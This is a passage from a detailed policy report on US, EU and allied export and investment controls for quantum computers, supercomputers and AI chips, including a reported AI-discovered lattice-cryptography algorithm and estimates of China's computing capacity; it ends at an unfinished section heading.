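Unlike the US government, the European Commission could add an item to the EU's common control list only if member states had accepted an international commitment to control it. Such commitments normally came from Wassenaar and similar groups. In the meantime, six member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, adopted national controls, so a company could face different rules depending on which EU country it exported from.

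The Commission proposed a way around this in a January 2024 white paper. Member states would confirm among themselves that they had made the necessary commitments, and the Commission would then add the items through its usual procedure, according to National Law Review. Member states did so on 23 May 2025, and the new entries, whose third character is 5, took effect on 15 November 2025. Crowell & Moring list 4A506 for quantum computers, along with the component entries in the table above. Britain scheduled matching changes for 16 December 2025.

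The Quantum Insider's *Switzerland Expands Export Controls to Include Quantum Technologies* (2025) describes Swiss plans for similar controls, which aim to prevent misuse without making Swiss research less competitive. By November 2026, SIPRI researcher Kolja Brockmann counted 38 countries in the coalition. The EU accounts for much of that number because its common list applies in all 27 member states.

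A coalition that excludes Russia avoids a Russian veto but has no common list or permanent body to keep its members' rules the same. Each government, or the EU, has to write every change into its own law. If the United States raised a cooling limit and Europe did not, a Finnish company would need permission for a sale that an American competitor could make without it. SIPRI also questions whether controls without multilateral consensus can last, and asks how they will affect international research.

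### What industry objects to

Nearly every quantum company buys or sells across borders. In *Quantum industry faces cross-border puzzle*, Goldstuck reports on a 2026 survey in which quantum industry associations in North America, Europe and Asia questioned 160 companies headquartered in 15 countries. Ninety per cent had foreign suppliers and 74% sold abroad. The companies named suppliers in 36 countries and customers in 49. The median company had suppliers in three countries and customers in three, and even businesses with fewer than ten employees traded internationally.

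The survey shows how many companies depend on foreign trade but not how much of that trade needs a licence. The most common locations for suppliers and customers were the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, which all belong to the group of countries that have similar controls or make exceptions for one another. No company headquartered in China took part, although some respondents had suppliers or customers there. The survey also left out universities. Its results are a good argument for making allied rules compatible, but they provide little evidence about the cost of restricting sales to China.

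Ivezic reports that the European industry group QuIC wants the EU to add South Korea to EU001, a general authorisation for exports to close partners. The request seems reasonable because South Korea has adopted similar quantum controls. American companies may also need licences for exports to a friendly country that has not yet qualified for the IEC exception. BIS presumes approval for most allies, but a small company still has to complete the paperwork and wait. BIS also gave exporters 60 days to prepare before the quantum controls applied to those countries.

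Huber rejects the controls more broadly, calling them "neither effective nor desirable". The US government has since moved further towards them with Executive Order 14413 of June 2026, which calls for keeping quantum-enabling technology from adversaries and coordinating controls with allies. The US also works with 12 other countries in the Quantum Development Group, which covers supply chains, research and investment security.

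Poorer countries have the least say in these arrangements. According to a report described in The Quantum Insider's *‘Qubits For Peace’* (2025), controls aimed at China also lock out researchers in the Global South. Under the American rule, officials review exports to most of these countries case by case rather than presuming denial, and consider whether the export could strengthen the military of a D:1 or D:5 country or destabilise the region. But a university in Kenya or Peru that wants a powerful refrigerator cannot count on approval as a German one can. For the country to qualify for the IEC exception, its government would first have to write export controls for an industry it may not have.

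## Where do quantum restrictions meet AI hardware policy?

Quantum computers and AI chips often appear in the same laws and press releases, but US export rules mostly treat them separately. No limit combines qubits with TPP or petaflops. The two subjects overlap more directly in data centres that house both kinds of processor and in the rule on American investment in China. Another link emerged in November 2026, when AI models began to find new algorithms for quantum computers.

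### Quantum computers and new transistors in one rule

The September 2024 rule that created entry 4A906 also covered equipment and knowledge for making advanced chips. Its most important addition for AI was entry 3E905, which covers technology for making gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In the fin-shaped transistors of most recent AI chips, the gate touches the current's path on three sides. In the newer design, the gate surrounds the path, which improves control of the current and reduces wasted power.

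The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that this efficiency would enable faster AI and other military and commercial applications, and that the chips should tolerate radiation better. BIS also said the technology produces chips for supercomputers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies*.

Entry 3E905 covers "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step in a chip factory, but not chip design files or the software that produces them. The rule also added worldwide licence requirements for two kinds of etching machine needed for this manufacturing. A finished chip with the new transistors falls under 3A090 if it is powerful enough. Nvidia's chips from the A100 to Rubin use fin-shaped transistors, so the control was aimed at a later generation.

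The quantum and transistor entries have little in common technically, but BIS put them in one rule because partner countries were adopting both sets of controls outside Wassenaar. The entries also share a review policy and qualify for the IEC licence exception. AI chips in 3A090 do not qualify for that exception, so the rules treat a quantum computer more like transistor manufacturing technology than like an H100.

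The same rule deleted paragraph 3A001.a.9, which covered "neural network integrated circuits" of any speed. BIS explained that 3A090 now covered chips for machine learning. The old paragraph identified chips by their purpose, as the quantum cryptography entry still does. Purpose had become a poor way to decide which chips to control, because ordinary phones contain neural network circuits, while the most powerful AI chips are graphics processors that also do other work.

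The controls on quantum and transistor items can also affect foreign investment in the United States. BIS controls these items for "regional stability" as well as national security, and it pointed exporters to the legal definition of "critical technologies". That definition includes items controlled for regional stability even if no multilateral group has adopted the control. A foreign investor in an American company that makes such items may therefore have to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can review the deal.

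### Limits on American investment

Investment can carry know-how as well as money, and some members of Congress have worried about this since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. The rule in U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) took effect on 2 January 2025. It bars Americans from some investments in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, and requires them to notify the Treasury of others:

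| What the Chinese company develops | Investment barred | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Training used more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if mainly on biological sequence data | Training used more than 10^23 operations |
| Supercomputer | 100 petaflops at double precision or 200 at single, within 41,600 cubic feet | No separate tier |
| Quantum computer | Any | No separate tier |
| Chip design | Meets the limits in 3A090.a, or works at 4.5 kelvin or below | Other integrated circuits |

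The investment rule covers some AI models because of their purpose, such as military use or mass surveillance, even if training took less computing than the rule otherwise requires. Its supercomputer definition uses the same speeds and volume as the EAR, and its 4.5-kelvin limit matches the export entry for low-temperature chips. Using the same numbers saves lawyers some work, but the same doubts about emulated speeds and the volume envelope then apply to the investment rule.

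The AI limits count the total operations in a training run, whereas the data-centre threshold of 12 million TPP is a rate. Take 758 H100s, just enough to exceed that threshold, and assume that training at 16 bits reaches 40% of their peak speed:

- one chip: 0.4 × 989.5 = about 396 trillion operations per second
- 758 chips: about 3 × 10^17 operations per second
- time to reach 10^23 operations: about 4 days
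- time to reach 10^25 operations: about 386 days

A Chinese developer could therefore exceed the data-centre threshold for a whole year without training a model large enough to trigger the investment ban. A common estimate of training operations is six times the active parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3 model, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24. On computing alone, an American investment in the developer of such a model would require notice but would not be banned. National Law Review reports that the Treasury chose the lowest notification threshold it had proposed, and that companies adapting someone else's model only for internal, non-commercial use are exempt.

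For quantum computers, the investment rule is much stricter than the export rule. An American company can generally sell a five-qubit teaching machine to a Chinese university, because the machine is far below the 34-qubit threshold in 4A906. But an American fund generally cannot invest in a Chinese company that is developing such a machine. The investment ban also covers producers of critical components such as dilution refrigerators, whatever their cooling power. Its definition of a quantum computer seems broad enough to include annealers, which 4A906 excludes.

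This difference is defensible. An exporter sells a machine with known specifications, while an investor pays for machines that do not exist yet and could easily outgrow a limit based on today's qubits. But the ban also covers companies whose products would be harmless.

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into a statute, the COINS Act. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that the act did not immediately change the existing rules but requires new Treasury regulations by March 2027. The act also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries.

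Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026) reports that the act makes supercomputing its own sector, whereas the existing rule includes it in the semiconductor category. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) says this may expand the restrictions, since the act also lists supercomputing among the technologies that require notice. For example, the Treasury could require notice of investments in the maker of a 90-petaflop machine, which is currently just below the threshold for the ban. Skadden still expects little practical effect at first.

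### A data centre with both kinds of processor

ABCI-Q, which the Japanese research institute AIST opened in 2025, has 2,020 Nvidia H100 GPUs and three quantum computers. Fujitsu supplied one that uses superconducting circuits, the American company QuEra supplied one with about 260 neutral atoms, and the Japanese start-up OptQC supplied one that calculates with pulses of light.

The H100s can simulate quantum programs before anyone runs them on real qubits. Together they have about 162 terabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the full state of 43 qubits at double precision (141 terabytes). In November 2025, researchers at Nvidia and the Jülich research centre in Germany simulated 50 qubits on a larger machine by compressing the data.

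AI chips can also help correct errors in quantum computers. An error-corrected quantum computer repeatedly measures some of its qubits, and an ordinary computer decodes the results, meaning it works out which faults have occurred. A superconducting machine produces new results about every microsecond, so a slow decoder falls further behind. In 2024 Google's AlphaQubit, a neural network, made about 6% fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder tested, but it was too slow to keep up. A version from December 2025 kept up on commercial AI chips for patches of qubits up to size 11.

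Decoding errors on today's quantum computers takes few chips. Google's Willow experiment in 2024 used a single workstation to decode in real time. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy thousands of H100s can still decode, so for now the AI chip limits restrict simulation more than error correction.

To see how the US rules would apply, suppose a supplier were equipping ABCI-Q today, or sending the same equipment to a laboratory in Shanghai:

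| Part | In Japan | In Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| 2,020 H100s (32 million TPP) | No licence under the chip rule, but the data-centre rule applies if Chinese companies can use 758 or more | Licence under 3A090 and the data-centre rule |
| The H100s as one machine | Supercomputer rule does not apply | A supercomputer at 135 petaflops with tensor cores, but not at 69 without them |
| QuEra's 260 atoms | Outside 4A906 unless the C-NOT error is 0.2% or less | The same |
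| OptQC's light pulses | Probably outside 4A906 | The same |
| A refrigerator with at least 600 microwatts of cooling power | Licence or IEC exception | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

The table assumes that each item is subject to US law, which may not be true of Japanese equipment. The Harvard-led group whose work QuEra builds on reported an error of about 0.5% in 2023, so a machine with that error would be outside the entry. OptQC's computer is harder to classify because entry 4A906 defines a physical qubit as a two-level quantum system, while this design stores information in continuous properties of light, which have no fixed pair of levels.

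The electronics that connect the two sides are also hard to classify. Entry 4A906.c covers control components and measurement devices "specially designed" for a quantum computer in the table. An H100 server is a general-purpose product, so using it as a decoder does not bring it under that paragraph. A custom control rack might fall under it, unless the manufacturer also sells the same rack for smaller quantum computers. The related entry 4D906 covers software for developing or producing such components, which does not seem to include error-decoding programs.

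The two policies differ most on remote use. If a Chinese start-up rents 800 of the H100s to simulate quantum circuits, the chips count towards the 12 million TPP just as they would if it were training a chatbot. Section 744.24 exempts recommender systems but not quantum research. However, it does not count qubits, so the same start-up could rent time on the QuEra machine without triggering it. Even if an upgrade brought that machine under 4A906, BIS's older advice that renting out computing capacity is not an export would generally still apply. Controls on weapons work and on sharing technology might also apply, as might Japanese law.

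The gap left by remote access is fairly small at present. Remote users get a program's results but learn much less about how to build the machine than engineers who can take it apart, and the 34-qubit limit mainly protects that knowledge. If a quantum computer were large enough to break encryption, the results themselves would be dangerous, and a rule that controlled only delivery of the machine would not cover them.

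### An AI model's attack on lattice encryption

On 30 November 2026, the American AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from an internal Claude model. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions. One kind of lattice problem is like solving a large set of equations in which every answer is slightly wrong. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that two American standards depend on such problems to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM helps two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

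The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems of this kind in quasi-polynomial time. That means the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. For large enough problems it is a huge improvement, but it can be useless for small ones. Compare 2^n with an invented quasi-polynomial cost of 2 raised to the power (log₂ n)⁴:

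- n = 256: 2^256 against 2^4,096, so the new method is far slower
- n = 65,536: the two costs are equal
- n = 1,048,576: 2^1,048,576 against 2^160,000, so the new method is far faster

The real algorithm has a different formula but a similar weakness at practical sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that the algorithm would take far more computing than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The online text of NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says the attack needs "21000" qubits, apparently because 2^1000 lost its superscript. Building 21,000 qubits would be a realistic engineering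 goal, but 2^1000 is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The design of the standards also limits the damage. The new algorithm mainly weakens systems that grow by making each mathematical block larger, whereas the standards keep the block size fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks.

The reviewers still expect someone to improve the attack soon. According to iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. In The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, the quantum computing expert Scott Aaronson says that exploiting it would take a quantum computer "which we don't have yet", though some people expect one within a few years. That is true but could mislead, because the machines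 people expect by then would be far too small for the attack in its present form.

### What new algorithms mean for hardware limits

The lattice result is no reason to change the numbers in 4A906, because no plausible quantum computer could run the attack. But a better algorithm can let a much smaller quantum computer break encryption, as the estimates for RSA-2048 have shown.

According to Jacobs's *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, IBM had set a target of 100,000 qubits by 2033. That was about a tenth of the qubits required by Gidney's 2025 estimate but just enough for Iceberg Quantum's estimate of early 2026, though IBM had not changed its hardware plan. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a further paper, from 23 November 2026, used AI to make a quantum attack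 on RSA-2048 more efficient.

Export controls can do little about this kind of progress, because they do not cover published research such as Anthropic's papers and no longer cover the weights of advanced AI models. The limits on AI chips may therefore now affect codebreaking, by making it harder for Chinese laboratories to run models that search for better attacks. The size of this effect is unknown, since finding an algorithm may take far less computing than training the model that finds it.

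Some weaknesses in encryption may be exploitable without a quantum computer. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that unreleased models had separately helped their researchers find flaws in the mathematics of some encryption now protecting the internet. These flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and did not say in their statement whether an attack would need a quantum computer. If it would not, limits on qubits would not protect against such an attack.

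Replacing the vulnerable encryption helps no matter who owns which machine. US agencies must move the key exchange of their most important systems to post-quantum methods by the end of 2030. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST, the standards agency, will publish a faster timetable for retiring older methods. The reviewers of the lattice attack also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics, so that one discovery cannot break everything. An early limit on quantum computers can allow more time for this work, but officials still won't know how much time they have.

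### Could quantum computers speed up AI training?

If quantum computers could train AI models much faster, a buyer might use them to get around the limits on AI chips, and BIS would have reason to regulate both technologies together. Some manufacturers encourage the idea that quantum computers will offer this speedup. In 2025 IonQ reported that adding a small quantum circuit to a language model improved its accuracy on a classification task. But an ordinary computer can simulate circuits of that size, so the result doesn't show that quantum computers train models faster.

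Junyu Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that a large error-corrected quantum computer could speed up training for some very large models, if most connections in the model were zero and training had certain other mathematical properties. They used ordinary computers to test whether these conditions were plausible, on models of up to 103 million parameters. Leading models are thousands of times larger, and their developers do not generally train them with most connections set to zero.

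Loading data is a serious obstacle to training AI on quantum computers. Training uses trillions of words, and a quantum computer has to load any data it uses into fragile quantum states. In 2023, Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer compared a single ordinary AI chip with an optimistic projection of a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits. They found that the quantum computer would take in data far more slowly. They also concluded that a quadratic speed-up, which reduces a million operations to a thousand, would usually be too small to make up for slow quantum operations.

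A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a training run takes 10^25 operations in a million steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Assume, generously, that a quantum computer gets a quadratic speed-up on every step and performs a million reliable operations per second:

- ordinary operations per step: 10^25 ÷ 10^6 = 10^19
- quantum operations per step: √10^19, or about 3.2 billion
- whole run: about 3.2 × 10^15 operations
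- time: 3.2 billion seconds, or about 100 years

A larger speed-up would change the answer, and after the events of November 2026 it would be unwise to assume that nobody will find one. But some apparent quantum advantages in machine learning have disappeared. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student, found an algorithm for ordinary computers that could recommend products almost as well as a well-known quantum algorithm.

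For now, AI chips help quantum computing more than quantum computers help AI. They simulate quantum circuits, decode errors and run the models that improve quantum algorithms. A 100-qubit computer would not help a Chinese company short of H100s train AI models, so there is little reason to count qubits towards a limit on AI hardware.

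## Have the restrictions held back Chinese supercomputing and quantum computing?

The restrictions have probably left China with much less AI computing capacity than it would otherwise have, but they did not stop it from building the fastest supercomputer in the public ranking. The outcomes differ mainly because large-scale AI computing needs far more chips than a single supercomputer. LineShine, which leads the ranking, contains 45,360 processors, whereas Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. China can design a competitive processor and make enough copies for one very large machine, but it cannot yet match Nvidia's output of AI chips, largely because it is short of fast memory. The evidence on quantum computing is thinner, and much of it comes from Chinese companies and state media.

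### Supercomputers

| Machine | Date | Linpack speed | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.9 petaflops | American (Intel) |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 93 petaflops | Chinese |
| Tianhe-2A (the upgraded Tianhe-2) | June 2018 | 61.4 petaflops | Intel, with Chinese accelerators |
| OceanLight and Tianhe-3 | Reported in 2021 | Over 1,000 petaflops each, unconfirmed | Chinese |
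| LineShine | June 2026 | 2,198 petaflops | Chinese design, manufacturer undisclosed |

Tianhe-2 is the easiest case to judge because the controls affected one machine with a known upgrade plan. The National University of Defense Technology, which built it for the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou, wanted newer Intel chips, but the United States blocked the sale in 2015. The university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine entered the ranking in June 2018. Its theoretical peak of about 101 petaflops was close to the figure originally planned. The ban seems to have delayed the upgrade by two or three years, and it gave the university a strong reason to put its own accelerator into service.

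China took the lead during the delay anyway. TaihuLight would almost certainly have existed without the 2015 ban, although people often cite it as proof that the ban backfired. It came first in the ranking only a year after the ban, while a new processor takes several years to design, and an earlier Sunway machine had already used Chinese processors in 2011. TaihuLight was also less useful than its Linpack speed suggested. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives TaihuLight's result on HPCG, a test that depends more on memory, as 0.371 petaflops, or 0.3% of its peak.

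China's next large machines, OceanLight (TaihuLight's successor) and Tianhe-3, never appeared in the TOP500 ranking. According to Tom's Hardware, they became known through papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. If the reports from 2021 are right, both passed one exaflop before Frontier, the first American machine to do so, appeared in the ranking in 2022. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they did not have permission to submit their machines. He said they wanted to avoid American attention and did not lack the capability. His account is second-hand, but the prize papers support it.

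The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* dates the end of Chinese submissions to the TOP500 to 2023, after the United States tightened its chip rules. The two exascale machines were already missing from the list by then, so the secrecy seems to have started with the most powerful systems. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports 18 Chinese machines and 163 American ones on the November 2026 list, though that count mostly reflects who submits.

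LineShine is the best evidence on the 2022 rules, because its development began in 2023. Each of its processors has 304 cores with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic, so the machine needs no GPUs. By Dongarra's figures, it occupies about 333 square metres, a little over half the floor area in BIS's example of the supercomputer envelope.

Doing without American chips has put Chinese supercomputing at a fairly small disadvantage. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine's efficiency as 52 gigaflops per watt, against 61 for El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. At El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would draw about 36 megawatts instead of 42. The gap is wider on the mixed-precision test, where El Capitan is about twice as fast.

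It is less clear how much foreign technology LineShine contains. Its designers have not named the chip's manufacturer or the manufacturing process, although The Next Web mentions reports that link the work to Huawei. The cores use an instruction set from the British company Arm. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or about 1.5 million gigabytes across the system. Chinese factories made very little of this memory before 2026, so some of it may have come from stocks that Chinese companies bought before BIS restricted it in December 2024.

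Without the controls, a Chinese centre could probably have bought a machine of similar speed with American chips in late 2024 or 2025, since El Capitan entered the ranking in November 2024. On that estimate, the rules delayed China's top machine by a year or two. If China has faster, undisclosed machines, the delay may have been shorter. Addison Snell, who runs the research company Intersect360, thinks Beijing submitted LineShine to win outside recognition for its chip design, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026).

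LineShine is weak evidence of China's position in AI. Dongarra puts its 8-bit speed at 40.2 quintillion operations per second, about the same as 20,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has four times that capacity, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

### China's share of AI computing

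Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, relays yearly figures that put the American share at 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power.

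A limit on chip performance should produce roughly the gap between those last two figures, since Chinese buyers got many chips but mostly weak ones. The rise in the American share is harder to interpret, because American companies were also spending far more on data centres than anyone else.

Estimates of the total capacity available to Chinese users vary widely. All of these use the H100's 8-bit speed as the unit:

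| What the estimate covers | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips, through 2025 (implied by Epoch AI's figures) | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips in China plus those rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | About 2.8 million |
| Capacity needed for China's AI workloads (ChinaTalk) | About 2.8 million |

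ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips from every source, while a companion article estimates the total from the computing power that Chinese chatbots, cameras and training runs would require. The two estimates agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the second depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. It finds that the workloads need about 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The article's own range for that share is 10 to 30%, which would put the total anywhere from 1.9 million to 5.6 million H100 equivalents. Its author acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

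Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing capacity by the end of 2025. The estimate starts from indictments and press investigations covering almost 300,000 H100 equivalents and adds an allowance for undetected cases. Two cases make up about 90% of the documented total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, and the allegations are largely unproven. The estimate also depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at about 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%.

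Even with this much smuggling, the chip limits appear to have reduced what Chinese companies got for their money. According to Epoch AI, they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the new licence requirement in April 2025. Those chips had the arithmetic capacity of about 220,000 H100s. In Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, an H100 costs about $25,000 from the manufacturer:

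- H100s for the same money: $18 billion ÷ $25,000 = 720,000
- capacity lost by buying H20s: 500,000 H100 equivalents, or about 70%

Nvidia might not have had that many H100s to sell, and the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than this comparison implies. But the loss is of the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's estimate of everything smugglers brought in.

### Memory, chipmaking equipment and rented chips

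Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia produces 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also rated about seven times as powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4% for 2026, even assuming that Huawei would make two million chips, and expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027.

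Memory is now the tightest limit. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

- 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply
- 510,000 with foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stockpiles or smugglers
- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory

Before the December 2024 control took effect, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The control has therefore taken about two years to have much effect, and Huawei's output in 2025 would have made it look like a failure.

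Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how much each Chinese chip can do. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, which is run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Some of this gap would exist without the controls, because SMIC was behind TSMC before they began. But Epoch AI expects SMIC's densest process to remain roughly a 5-nanometre one until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC moves on to finer ones.

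Software adds to the problem. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, but Epoch AI reports that it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4 model, from April 2026, did use Huawei chips for some of its training, according to Reuters. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that Huawei did not specify which stage of training used its chips. The significance of the claim depends on the stage, because the first one, when a model learns from trillions of words, takes far more computing than later adjustments.

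*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that better software makes limits on hardware futile. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on Nvidia H20s, American chips it could buy legally. This is good evidence that the 2023 limits still left Chinese developers with a useful chip, but not that they could manage without American hardware. More efficient training also helps American companies, which can use the same methods on many more chips.

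Nobody has a good estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* projects that China will own less than 5% as much AI computing capacity as America in 2026, but calls the amount it accesses remotely unknown. ChinaTalk lists this amount as one of the two biggest uncertainties in its count. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is too recent to have had a measurable effect, since existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence. Up to that date, computing rented abroad will have made up for some of the chip shortage inside China.

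### Quantum computing

RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, a June 2025 commentary from a security research institute in London, argues that the controls disrupted the work of Chinese laboratories and the training of their staff, but also forced those laboratories to work with Chinese suppliers on improving parts they would otherwise have imported. China had laid the foundations for a domestic supply chain years earlier, with strong state support and warnings of American quantum controls from as early as 2018, and in RUSI's account the controls mainly gave Chinese suppliers customers.

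Dilution refrigerators are the strongest evidence that the restrictions have spurred Chinese production. Chinese laboratories used to depend on imports, mainly from British, Finnish and American suppliers, Asia Times reports. PostQuantum's *China's Quantum Supply Chain* counts at least ten Chinese manufacturers by 2026, up from none, according to a summary on quantum.security. The US added CSSC Pengli, a Chinese cryogenics company, to its Entity List in 2023. The company's founder called the list an honour roll because orders from Chinese customers surged once they could no longer get American equipment.

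ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base* credits the controls with a two-year boom in which China went from having no suppliers of cryogenic equipment to having more than all other countries combined. The dates do not fit this claim well. In Global Times' *China makes breakthrough on dilution refrigerator for quantum computing chips* (2024), the leader of a Chinese research team says that deliveries of its EZ-Q Fridge began in the second quarter of 2023, more than a year before BIS restricted refrigerators in September 2024. CGTN (2024) reported on another model, Origin Quantum's SL1000, in June 2024. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, so their praise for the products deserves caution, but the dates are easier to check. The earlier Entity List decisions and the expectation of more controls may still have encouraged the work.

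The number of suppliers is also a poor measure of what they can make. Ten small companies may produce fewer good refrigerators than Bluefors does alone, and they may still import some of the parts. The analysts Cho and Shagina still considered refrigerators a choke point in August 2026, according to The Quantum Insider. Figures on cooling power, failure rates or sales outside China would help settle the disagreement, but the reports above give few of them.

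Control electronics seem to have advanced further than quantum processors. Origin Quantum's Tianji 4.0 control system, from 2025, can run more than 500 qubits, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *China Quantum Computing Companies 2026*. The company's main commercial computer, Wukong, dates from January 2024 and has 72 qubits, and China Daily still gave that figure for the company's processors in March 2026. QNI's *Origin Quantum*, an anonymous company directory, lists a newer chip called Wukong-180 but gives no performance figures.

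Chinese university laboratories have done better. In March 2025 the University of Science and Technology of China published results from Zuchongzhi 3.0, a superconducting processor with 105 qubits and a two-qubit error rate of about 0.4%. Google's Willow has the same number of qubits and a somewhat lower error rate. The United States had added the university to the Entity List less than a year earlier, so the university may have built much of the machine with equipment it already owned. The result shows that China was close to the leading American laboratories when the controls took effect. It is too early to tell whether China can keep up using its own parts.

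QuantumCTek, which BIS listed in 2021, was still aiming for a self-reliant supply chain more than four years later. In a March notice from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), the company says it will keep investing in core components for quantum computers and will work to have more parts for its measuring instruments made in China. This fits RUSI's finding of both disruption and progress better than it fits the claim that the controls simply backfired.

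### Buying time or building competitors?

The argument that controls delay China's progress is strongest for AI chips. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, the memory stockpile is running out, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that a shortage of computing power forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and reducing their vulnerability to future restrictions.

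The delay will not last forever. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028, but at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026. The gap with Nvidia matters less if a military or an AI company needs a fixed amount of computing for some purpose.

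People who think export controls strengthen Chinese competitors point to those companies' sales. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, which Epoch AI attributes to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the H20 restrictions. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will meet about 86% of a $67 billion domestic market for AI chips by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. These sales fund research, and Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, which helps Huawei fix them.

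China's own policy also contributed to this change. After the US lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. It might have done something similar without any American controls, to get its companies to buy Chinese products, but probably later, because its AI developers would have lost access to better chips.

Both arguments can be right, because the controls can leave China with less computing capacity while giving Huawei a larger share of it. Chinese suppliers can also replace imports more easily when volumes are small. A supercomputer needs tens of thousands of processors and a quantum laboratory needs a handful of refrigerators, so a new supplier can meet most of the national demand fairly quickly. RUSI expects Chinese quantum suppliers to start exporting to Europe soon. AI chips require enormous factories with equipment that only a few foreign companies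 make, and the controls have so far caused a much larger shortage of them.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

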